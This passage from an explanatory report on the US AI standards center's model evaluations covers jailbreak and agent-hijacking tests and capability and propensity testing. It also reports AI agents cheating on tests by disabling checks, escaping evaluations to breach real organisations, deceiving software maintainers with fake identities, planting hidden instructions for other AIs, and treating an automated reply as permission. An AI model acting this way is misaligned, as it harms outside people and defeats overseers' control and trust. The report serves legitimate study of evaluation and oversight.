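Two intervals can overlap slightly even when there is good evidence of a difference, so the overlap alone doesn't settle the question. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two sets of runs directly, leads to the same conclusion. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time. The later version may well be better, but ten runs aren't enough to show it firmly.

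With 50 runs of each version and the same success rates, the intervals would be about 19–44 percent and 46–72 percent and would no longer overlap. The extra runs take time and computing power, which are both scarce when a launch date is near. Even 50 runs would measure performance only on that one range.

It is even harder to measure how much a model helps a real person do something dangerous, compared with what that person could do without it. Researchers call this added help "uplift", and NIST has asked for public comment on a draft about how to evaluate it.

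### Finding weaknesses in safeguards

In the 2024 Sonnet test, the institutes mainly measured how often known jailbreaks worked. By 2025 the center was also looking for new weaknesses and working with developers as they fixed them.

In July 2025 the center tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the center had early access to the product and continued testing after its release. Its staff found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that, under certain conditions, could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on other websites. The staff first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then found a way to exploit them by also hijacking the agent. The work therefore required people who understood both conventional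 software security and AI. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day.

Anthropic gave the center and the UK institute several versions of its classifiers, which are separate AI filters that try to detect and block jailbreaks. The testers also got models with varying levels of protection, including none, along with internal documentation and the classifiers' scores. They found several kinds of weakness. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some of them and restructured its safeguards in response to one attack.

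Few real attackers have this much access, so a government team's success doesn't show how easily a criminal would succeed. But the extra access lets testers find problems faster. The UK's AI Security Institute said its work on safeguards was meant to inform governments about AI's risks and help developers strengthen their systems.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day in September 2025. Each chose its own examples, and both emphasized problems they had fixed. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. These documents are good evidence that the center can find serious flaws, but they don't show whether any went unfixed.

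In June 2026, the strength of one model's safeguards affected whether it could stay on the market. The government placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, three days after their release. By Anthropic's account, officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities, so it suspended both models for everyone. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* gives the same dates and also attributes the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak.

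Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The center tested the old and new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic wrote that the center's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The company published this account of the center's opinion on the day the controls were lifted, and it would be more convincing if it included the test results.

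### More than 40 evaluations

In May 2026 NIST said that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total appears to cover tests before and after release. If the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024, the center averaged about two evaluations a month, which suggests that testing had become regular work.

NIST did not break the number down by company, model or type of risk. Forty evaluations could mean forty models, or a dozen models tested several times each. One evaluation might cover four subjects, as the Sonnet test did, while another might be a short check of a single safeguard. NIST's wording suggests, but does not confirm, that the total leaves out Chinese models that the center tests without an agreement.

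The total also doesn't show how often the center finished in time for a developer to change a model before launch, or how often a developer made changes. Outsiders can judge the quality of the work only from the evaluations that the center or a developer has chosen to publish.

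## What have the center's published evaluations found?

Nearly all the evaluations the center has published since its 2025 renaming are of Chinese models. It released at least five of these between September 2025 and July 2026, covering models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Each time, it found that the Chinese model was behind the best American ones. The gap was small in science and mathematics and large in hacking. The findings on cost and security changed more. In 2025 the center found that DeepSeek's models were poor value and easy to subvert. In 2026 it found that a newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on most tests, and that a Z.ai model was fairly resistant to attack.

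| Chinese model | Published | American models compared | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | performance, cost, security, political content, adoption |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | December 12, 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | performance, political content, adoption |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | performance, cost |
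| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | performance, security |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 23, 2026 | not named | hacking |

The GPT models and gpt-oss come from OpenAI, and Opus and Mythos from Anthropic.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

For the first report, the center tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Some were public, and the center had built others with universities and federal agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best model, V3.1.

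The next three reports repeat some of these tests, so readers can follow the gap over time. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the Chinese model's score in percent, and the second is the best American score in the same report. GPQA is a set of science questions written by experts with PhD-level training, and SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in real software. The cyber column shows scores on Cybench for the first two models and on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a harder set of hacking challenges, for the last two.

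| Chinese model | GPQA | SWE-bench Verified | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79 / 87 | 55 / 67 | 40 / 74 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 84 / 87 | 56 / 67 | 40 / 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90 / 96 | 74 / 81 | 32 / 71 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91 / 96 | 75 / 90 | 39 / 71 |

The written summaries sometimes understate how well the Chinese models performed. In its Kimi K2 Thinking report, CAISI called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. Yet Kimi scored 50.5 percent on CVE-Bench, one of the two cyber benchmarks, compared with 36.7 percent for V3.1. It also beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

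For the later reports, the center combined the benchmarks into one score per model, using a method from educational testing called item response theory. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

The center estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, these scores imply that Opus 4.6 would succeed about 76 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent.

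The center measures the gap in months by finding when American models reached the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that model to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking alone, it matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. These results suggest that the lag was shrinking by mid-2026, although the center changed some of the benchmarks between the two reports.

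A single score also hides differences between subjects. The method assumes that tasks differ only in difficulty, so a model that does well on hard mathematics should also do well on hard hacking tasks. V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics contests but about 32 percent on the hacking challenges. The center gave its five subject areas equal weight, and a heavier weight on mathematics would have shortened the eight-month gap. The 32 percent is partly an estimate, because the center ran only some of the challenges and used the statistical model to predict results for the rest.

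DeepSeek's technical report put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. The center attributed the difference from its own result to the choice of tests, and said it had committed to its set before seeing any results. Two of its nine benchmarks were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. In one of these, PortBench, a model must rewrite a software tool in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent, although Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

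Private tests are hard for outsiders to check. A Russian-language article, takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), reported the complaint that nobody could reproduce the V4 Pro results and that the gap was widest on the private tests. The second claim is wrong, because the widest gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, and the center describes the underlying CTF-Archive benchmark as public. But the private tests had the next widest gaps, 34 and 33 points, so leaving them out would make V4 Pro look noticeably better overall.

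### Cost

In 2025 the center reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini. MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek cost 35 percent more, which understates the difference. If GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less, the DeepSeek model cost about 54 percent more.

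In the May 2026 evaluation, by contrast, V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. The center used GPT-5.4 mini for comparison because it was the only American model left after excluding those that performed much worse than V4 Pro or cost much more per token (the small unit of text by which developers bill).

Critics quoted by takoekino.pro called this filter convenient because it compared DeepSeek's flagship with one of OpenAI's small models. I don't find the objection very strong.

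A price comparison is useful only if the two models perform similarly, and these two had close overall scores, 800 and 749. The result also favored DeepSeek. A more serious limitation is that the center compared costs only on tasks that both models solved, which excludes what users spend on failed attempts.

Artificial Analysis, a private company that tests models, has published much larger price differences. It found that a complex task cost $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 with Claude Fable 5, according to Los Angeles Times' *China's AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a 'death zone'* (2026). That comparison, between a cheap model and one of the most capable available, matters to customers whose work doesn't need the better model. The center's method suits customers who have already decided how good the model must be.

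### Hijacking and jailbreaks

In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent follows them instead of doing its user's work. In the 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than the American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

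GLM-5.2 did far better the next year. The center put it in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and tried to get it to carry out four malicious tasks. For each model, staff used whichever of 31 publicly known attacks had worked best in trial runs. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The center then used an automated system to search for new attacks, and GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task, with five runs.

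The results on misuse were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when staff gave it ten tasks that involved building a working attack, without saying that the purpose was malicious, it never refused. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. The center did not check whether those answers were correct, so the test doesn't show how much they would help someone.

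It is hard to tell how much of the security gap comes from the models being Chinese and how much from their being open-weight. In the GLM-5.2 report, the center tested the American models through the companies' online services, with their filters on. It downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. The center's reason was that customers would get the models in these forms. That is a sensible comparison for a business choosing between the two, but some of the difference may come from the filters.

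An American open-weight model without filters would be a better control. The center included one, gpt-oss, in its 2025 tests, but NIST's summary combines all the American models into a single figure of 8 percent. The American models in the 2026 security tests were all closed. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model from any country can remove its tendency to refuse. The center acknowledged that, for this reason, its jailbreak results give only a lower bound on misuse.

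The center tested downloaded weights and warned that the developers' own online services might give different results, especially on security. These tests also can't show what a company does with the data its customers send.

### How the center scored political content

The center asked the models about politically sensitive subjects and checked their answers for Chinese Communist Party narratives. i-HLS, a security news site, reported that the 2025 test had 190 questions. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" narratives as the American models. NIST's summary gives only that ratio, so DeepSeek's actual rate could still be low.

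The Kimi K2 Thinking report gives rates. The center measured the percentage of party talking points that each answer agreed with, then averaged the results. Kimi's answers agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. R1-0528 had a similar score in Chinese. The center had added questions since its September report, so the two reports' scores are not comparable.

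The score measures agreement with a list, so the results depend on who wrote the list. It may also miss censorship in which a model declines to answer. The test covers only one government's messages. MeriTalk noted that the center had left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI that others had found producing misinformation and hateful language. The center chose this subject because looking for foreign influence is one of its assigned tasks, but the results are not evidence that American models are politically neutral.

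### Kimi K3 and hacking

The center and the UK institute tested Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot released it. Moonshot did not plan to publish the weights until several days later, so the testers presumably used a hosted version. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests.

The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, while the strongest American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target. The top American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

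GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent in this report and 21.4 percent in its own report earlier that month. The institutes don't explain the difference, which seems too large to attribute to the published margin of error.

The second test is a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself if someone gave it initial access. They noted that the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

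These results say little about Kimi K3's general ability, and the institutes called them preliminary. Its overall cyber score rested on ExploitBench alone.

### Do outside tests agree?

Most outside tests show American models ahead, but they differ on the size of the gap and how it is changing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected to the May 2026 chart, which appeared to show the American lead growing. Artificial Analysis's index showed a roughly constant gap. In *China's AI boom triggers global tech realignment*, Fong cited a later version of that index, which scored V4 Pro at 53, GPT-5.6 Sol at 61 and Claude Opus 5 at 63.

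The UK institute estimated that Chinese developers were six to ten months behind in 2025 but about four months behind in some cases by mid-2026, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, a Swedish article based on Financial Times reporting. Its tests concentrated on cyber skills, where the center also estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind. The two institutes' findings agree closely, but they often work together and share methods, so their measurements are not fully independent.

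Rankings can also change quickly. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but it had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). A high general ranking doesn't contradict the poor hacking results, since the two measure different things.

### Security findings and trade policy

Lutnick used the first DeepSeek report to promote American products. He said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted." The tests can't support such a broad claim, because the center examined three models from one Chinese company. The Decoder wrote that the center probably had a political agenda of its own.

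The later reports partly answer that charge, because they are drier and include findings that don't help American sellers, such as V4 Pro's lower cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. Publishing the methods also helps, although readers still have to trust the center on the private tests.

In Congress, the security and commercial arguments remain closely linked. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) opened a November report on Chinese models by comparing them to Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment American carriers bought despite security warnings. The committee concluded that low cost and near-frontier performance were driving adoption, and that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at that price. It also warned that Chinese models might behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations could miss. Backdoors would be an obvious example. The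 center's job includes looking for them, but NIST doesn't describe such a search in any of its accounts of the five evaluations.

### What readers can learn about American models

Most of the center's recent public figures on American models come from these reports, which use those models for comparison, and the figures are informative about capability. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on ExploitBench, against 21 percent for GLM-5.2. The Kimi K3 report shows that the best American models could often take full control of their target. American models were the best at hacking in these tests. The center ran them with the companies' filters off, so members of the public would have had a harder time getting the same help.

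The reports contain much less about the weaknesses of American models. The center has released no comparable series on the models it tests under its agreements with developers, and the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 date from 2024. Chinese developers, who have no such agreements, had no say over publication of the reports on their models.

In the center's tests, the Chinese models trailed, and DeepSeek's 2025 models were much easier to jailbreak than the American models tested beside them. The center also found serious flaws in American systems, specifically in ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's safeguards.

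DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from October 2026, tests AI models on questions whose answers could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built it with the center and tried its 600 questions on about 30 frontier models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models were generally about 50 percent accurate and that the best reached about 67 percent. Even when a model recognized that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. FedScoop reported these results for the models as a group, so they don't show which developers most need to improve their models.

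## Which frontier risks does a security and standards mandate keep, and which does it drop?

The center's mandate keeps the risks that involve an adversary, such as a criminal who uses a model to break into a network or a foreign government that hides a backdoor in a model. It leaves out AI systems that exceed their instructions on their own, the automation of AI research, discrimination, and synthetic content such as deepfakes. The center has still done some work on systems that exceed their instructions, but there is no public sign that it works on the other three.

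The table compares the tasks AISI took on in 2023 and 2024 with the six tasks in Lutnick's 2025 statement, which still apply, and with the center's known work since then.

| Risk | Aims in 2023–24 | 2025 mandate | Known work since the renaming | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Hacking tests on American and Chinese models | Named in the mandate |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Capability tests; a chemistry benchmark built with Scale AI | Named in the mandate |
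| Foreign influence | Not a listed test | Yes, for adversaries' models | Tests for Chinese Communist Party narratives | Named in the mandate |
| Hidden backdoors | Not a listed test | Yes, for adversaries' models | No published search | Named in the mandate |
| Weak safeguards | Tested in 2024 | Only through general wording on security | Jailbreaks, agent hijacking, red-teaming with developers | Not named but worked on |
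| Loss of control and deception | Yes, as autonomy and autonomous malicious behavior | No, for American models | A study of cheating in tests; advice on responding to incidents | Not named but worked on |
| Automation of AI research | Yes | No | None published | No sign of work |
| Discrimination and other social harms | Yes, "where appropriate" | No | None at the center | No sign of work |
| Synthetic content | Yes, as authentication standards | No | None at the center; another NIST laboratory studies deepfakes | No sign of work |

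Cyberattacks and weapons have been top priorities under both administrations. According to OpenAI, by September 2025 the center had spent more than a year evaluating the company's models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. A March 2026 NIST presentation lists the same three subjects for the center's national security tests.

A place in the mandate does not guarantee work that outsiders can see, and the center has published no search for backdoors.

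The instruction to measure and improve the security of AI systems is broad enough to cover safeguards, although Lutnick did not mention jailbreaks or refusals, and the center has worked on them extensively. Developers waive their terms of service so that its staff can attack their models. The staff also built an automated system that generates attacks, then keeps and varies the ones that work best, to measure how much effort it takes to break a model. NIST built it because fixed tests often overstate how well a model withstands an attacker who adapts. The attack that the center developed against ChatGPT Agent in 2025 worked about half the time.

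The closest the center has come to publishing on loss of control is a blog post by Hamin and Edelman, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. It describes how the center built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its old tests for models that had succeeded by cheating. Some had looked up the answers to hacking challenges on the internet. Others had crashed a server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the flaw they were supposed to find, or had disabled the checks in a programming test. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3 percent of the transcripts from Cybench and 4.8 percent of those from the center's version of CVE-Bench.

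Hamin and Edelman treat cheating as a measurement problem because it inflates a model's score. They advise other testers to read transcripts, close loopholes and put clear rules in the prompt. But nobody had asked the models to cheat, so the transcripts are also evidence of how models behave when a shortcut is available. The center evidently has the tools to study that behavior.

In 2024 AISI tested how well models could improve a machine-learning model, but none of the five evaluations since the renaming covers AI research. Apollo Research, which tests whether models can evade safety evaluations, has asked NIST to address the threats from automated AI research and from "internal deployment", a developer's use of its own models inside the company. A test shortly before public release may come too late for these threats, since the developer's staff may already have used the model for months.

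Any work NIST does on discrimination and synthetic content now falls to its Information Technology Laboratory. The laboratory has a program on generated text, images, video and code, and a project called Guardians of Forensic Evidence, which is meant to show whether deepfake detection tools are reliable enough for court. A third program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, gives organizations resources for evaluating the effects of their own systems. NIST is also revising its AI Risk Management Framework, and the AI Action Plan calls on NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

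Some of this narrowing began before Lutnick. AISI's first major guidance for developers, AI 800-1, was about misuse, which by definition involves a person with bad intentions. In September 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, welcomed the draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, but noted that AISI would also need guidance on accidents and misalignment (a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend). The second draft, which NIST opened for comment until March 2025 in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, was still about misuse.

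### Capability and propensity

Besides its capabilities, a model has propensities, meaning things it tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving people or exceeding its instructions. Capability and propensity combine in a simple way when a model might attack a target that nobody told it to attack:

P(unsanctioned attack succeeds) = P(model attempts it) × P(success, given an attempt)

In a capability test, the tester orders the model to attack, so the first factor is close to 1 and the result estimates the second. The second factor is the right one to measure when the concern is a human attacker, because the attacker supplies the intention and will keep rewording the request until the model complies. The model's own inclinations matter only insofar as they hinder the attacker.

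In a propensity test, the tester gives the model a legitimate task, leaves a forbidden route open without hinting that the model should take it, and watches whether it does. The test therefore needs a believable environment, clear limits, and someone to read the transcripts, since an automatic score usually records only whether the model finished the task.

Security work tends to focus on capability because it starts by assuming an adversary. Lutnick asked for evaluations of "AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security", and the agencies that help the center have expertise in weapons and hacking, where capability is the main unknown. Tests for agent hijacking fall between capability and behavior, since they measure how an agent behaves, but only after an attacker has planted instructions for it.

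There are also practical reasons to prefer capability tests. One success is enough to prove that a model can do something, whereas no number of clean runs proves that it never will. Suppose a model oversteps its limits once in 1,000 runs. The chance of seeing this at least once in 100 test runs is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5 percent,

so the testers would probably miss it. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 runs without a single violation. A popular product may go through that many tasks in minutes.

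The model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. A model could hold back in a capability test too, but a high score is hard to fake. OpenAI made a similar admission about its own tests in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, writing that not having observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

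In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had breached its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had broken out of one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

A cyber capability test would have given only partial warning of the breach, which itself happened while OpenAI was running a cyber evaluation. Such a test would have shown that the agents were good at finding and exploiting flaws, and therefore that an escape would be serious. A test in which staff order an agent to get out of its test environment might have exposed the weak point in advance. But neither test would have shown that the agents would attack an outside company when their task was to solve an exercise.

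The UK institute had a similar incident on July 28 and published a much fuller account. An alert went off during a routine cyber test, and within an hour the staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then checked all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand. According to the institute's incident report, they found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

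The models set up fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to manipulate real people who maintain software projects. They also sent people deceptive emails and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to read, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In one run, an agent submitted a change to someone's code containing such hidden instructions, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the change.

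Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was not surprised. The UK institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. But he was surprised that the institute had run such agents without isolating them from the network.

Willison is right about the precautions, but that doesn't invalidate the finding. Removing a filter shows what a model would do without it, which is the purpose of a propensity test. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* quotes the institute explaining that it never told the agent to deceive anyone. Some tasks were misconfigured, so agents wrongly concluded that no permitted solution existed, and the institute thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. But in some runs, the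 agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

The institute's findings had been very different only months earlier. Its first trends report, in December 2025, described early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy but no harmful spontaneous behavior in any model it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Either newer models behave worse, or they can do things that older ones could not, or both.

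Two other disclosures followed the Hugging Face breach. In late July, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained access to three organizations' systems during its cyber evaluations because a mistake had left a contractor's test environment connected to the internet. In September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files.

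### Astra's attacks in simulation

The UK institute then used what it had learned from the earlier incidents to build a test for this kind of behavior, and published the results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on September 28, 2026. The testers gave the model a security task to see whether it would attack software outside the task's limits. The model worked inside a simulation, so it could not reach live systems, and the testers again switched off its cyber classifiers.

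In a supply-chain attack, an intruder corrupts software that other people will install. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. According to Help Net Security, Astra invented identities to deceive developers, slipped malicious code into open-source projects, and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

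Unclear instructions may explain part of the rate. After the institute rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra completed attacks on simulated internet targets only occasionally. Those remaining attacks are still failures, because the new instructions clearly ruled them out.

Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking is useful if a person reads the request, because a real supervisor might have stopped the attack.

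OpenAI claims that Astra broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol across its own alignment tests. This claim and the British result could both be correct despite the apparent contradiction, because OpenAI was summarizing tests on many kinds of rule, while the UK institute tested one kind of misconduct. The institute's figure also counts completed attacks, so it depends on both factors in the formula above. A more skilled model will complete more attacks even if it attempts no more of them. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the institute found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general more often than the older models.

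The test's main weakness is that Astra may have recognized the simulation. It could have behaved better because it detected signs of a test, or worse because it treated the environment as unreal. The institute concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

### What a capability test shows about the same model

The UK institute has also run a capability test on Astra, so the two methods can be compared on one model. The test, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute designed it in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

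Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in all 11 completed runs and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12. The median cost per successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because of a setup error, the models started with more access than the testers intended, but still without login credentials.

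Even a perfect record over so few runs leaves some uncertainty. When every run succeeds, the lower end of the 95 percent Wilson interval is 1/(1 + *z*²/*n*), or about 74 percent for 11 runs and 76 percent for 12.

This result matters a great deal to a government that has to defend networks, because an attacker who obtained Astra without its safeguards could automate work that now takes skilled people. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre stressed in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, or that it could evade a competent security team.

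But Zero Energy can't show whether Astra would attack anyone unprompted, because the testers told it to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed unsanctioned attacks in 6.3 percent of the simulated runs and had targeted real people in July, yet someone who saw only its Zero Energy score would conclude that it was harmless next to Astra. It wasn't good enough to break into a hardened network, but it could still trick a volunteer who maintained a software project.

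The formula also shows why capability tests become less informative as models improve. If a model can't carry out an attack, a capability test is enough to rule out the danger, whatever its inclinations. Once a model succeeds at nearly every attempt, the risk depends almost entirely on how often it tries. For attacks that Astra can complete reliably, a harder hacking test would add little to an estimate of the danger of Astra acting on its own.

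NIST has published no figure from the center comparable to the 29.2 percent. In October, the center recommended ten practices with the NSA and CISA, which NIST published as *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. The practices cover how a company should prepare for and contain such an incident, not how likely a particular model is to cause one.

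### What the standards half adds

The center's other job is to help industry write standards. Its largest project of this kind is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which it launched on February 17, 2026 with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the main reason as adoption, since businesses may hold back from using agents if they can't trust them or if agents from different companies can't work together.

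NIST's initiative on AI agent standards has three parts. NIST helps industry draft standards for agents and promotes American leadership in the international bodies that adopt them. It works with the National Science Foundation to support open protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging information between agents and with other software. It also researches agent security and identity. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) adds that NIST is developing security evaluations, partly so that customers can compare products.

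Research on identity could help with some of what went wrong in July. If an agent had to prove which system it was and whom it was acting for, a website could refuse it or limit what it did. The research also covers authorization, meaning what an agent may do on someone's behalf. For example, a company could let an agent read a customer database but not change it. These controls don't depend on why an agent misbehaves, so they work equally well on one hijacked by a hacker and one that oversteps by itself. They would not have stopped an agent from signing up to GitHub under a human name, unless GitHub could tell that it wasn't human.

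The center began collecting advice on agent security shortly before it launched the initiative. ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026), a notice from the private body that coordinates American standards, says the center wanted to know how developers measure and improve security. The examples MeriTalk quoted from the center's request were hijacking, backdoors and "other exploits", which all involve an attacker. But the center also asked how to limit and monitor an agent's access to its surroundings, a question that applies whether or not there is an attacker. It received about 400 responses, and by March it was planning guidelines on agent security.

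Standards can also improve testing. In early 2026 the center released draft guidelines for running automated evaluations that others can understand and repeat, along with publications on evaluation statistics and on monitoring models after release. If two laboratories follow the same rules about which tools a model may use, their scores are easier to compare.

Still, a voluntary standard doesn't show whether a model meets it. A standard might call for an agent to stay within the limits its operator sets, but to find out whether Astra does so, someone has to run it many times and read what it did. A developer can also ignore the standard. Few developers would knowingly ship an agent that attacks strangers, but one could adopt the standard in good faith and be wrong about its own model. Standards also take time because many companies have to agree on them, while developers now replace their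 leading models every few months.

The two activities depend on each other in at least one situation, an audit. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI. According to RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and to keep them from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Each company would also have an outside auditor or evaluator check whether its controls work. RedState, a conservative site that favors the administration, pointed out that the accord contains no standards for this. Without them, each auditor has to decide what counts as working. The center could supply a standard and use its own tests to check whether models that pass an audit behave better.

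At NIST, however, agent standards are also part of a wider program to promote AI use. An April presentation by NIST (2026) covered both consistent measurement of AI systems and plans for agents that raise manufacturing productivity and protect critical infrastructure.

### Is a narrower mandate better?

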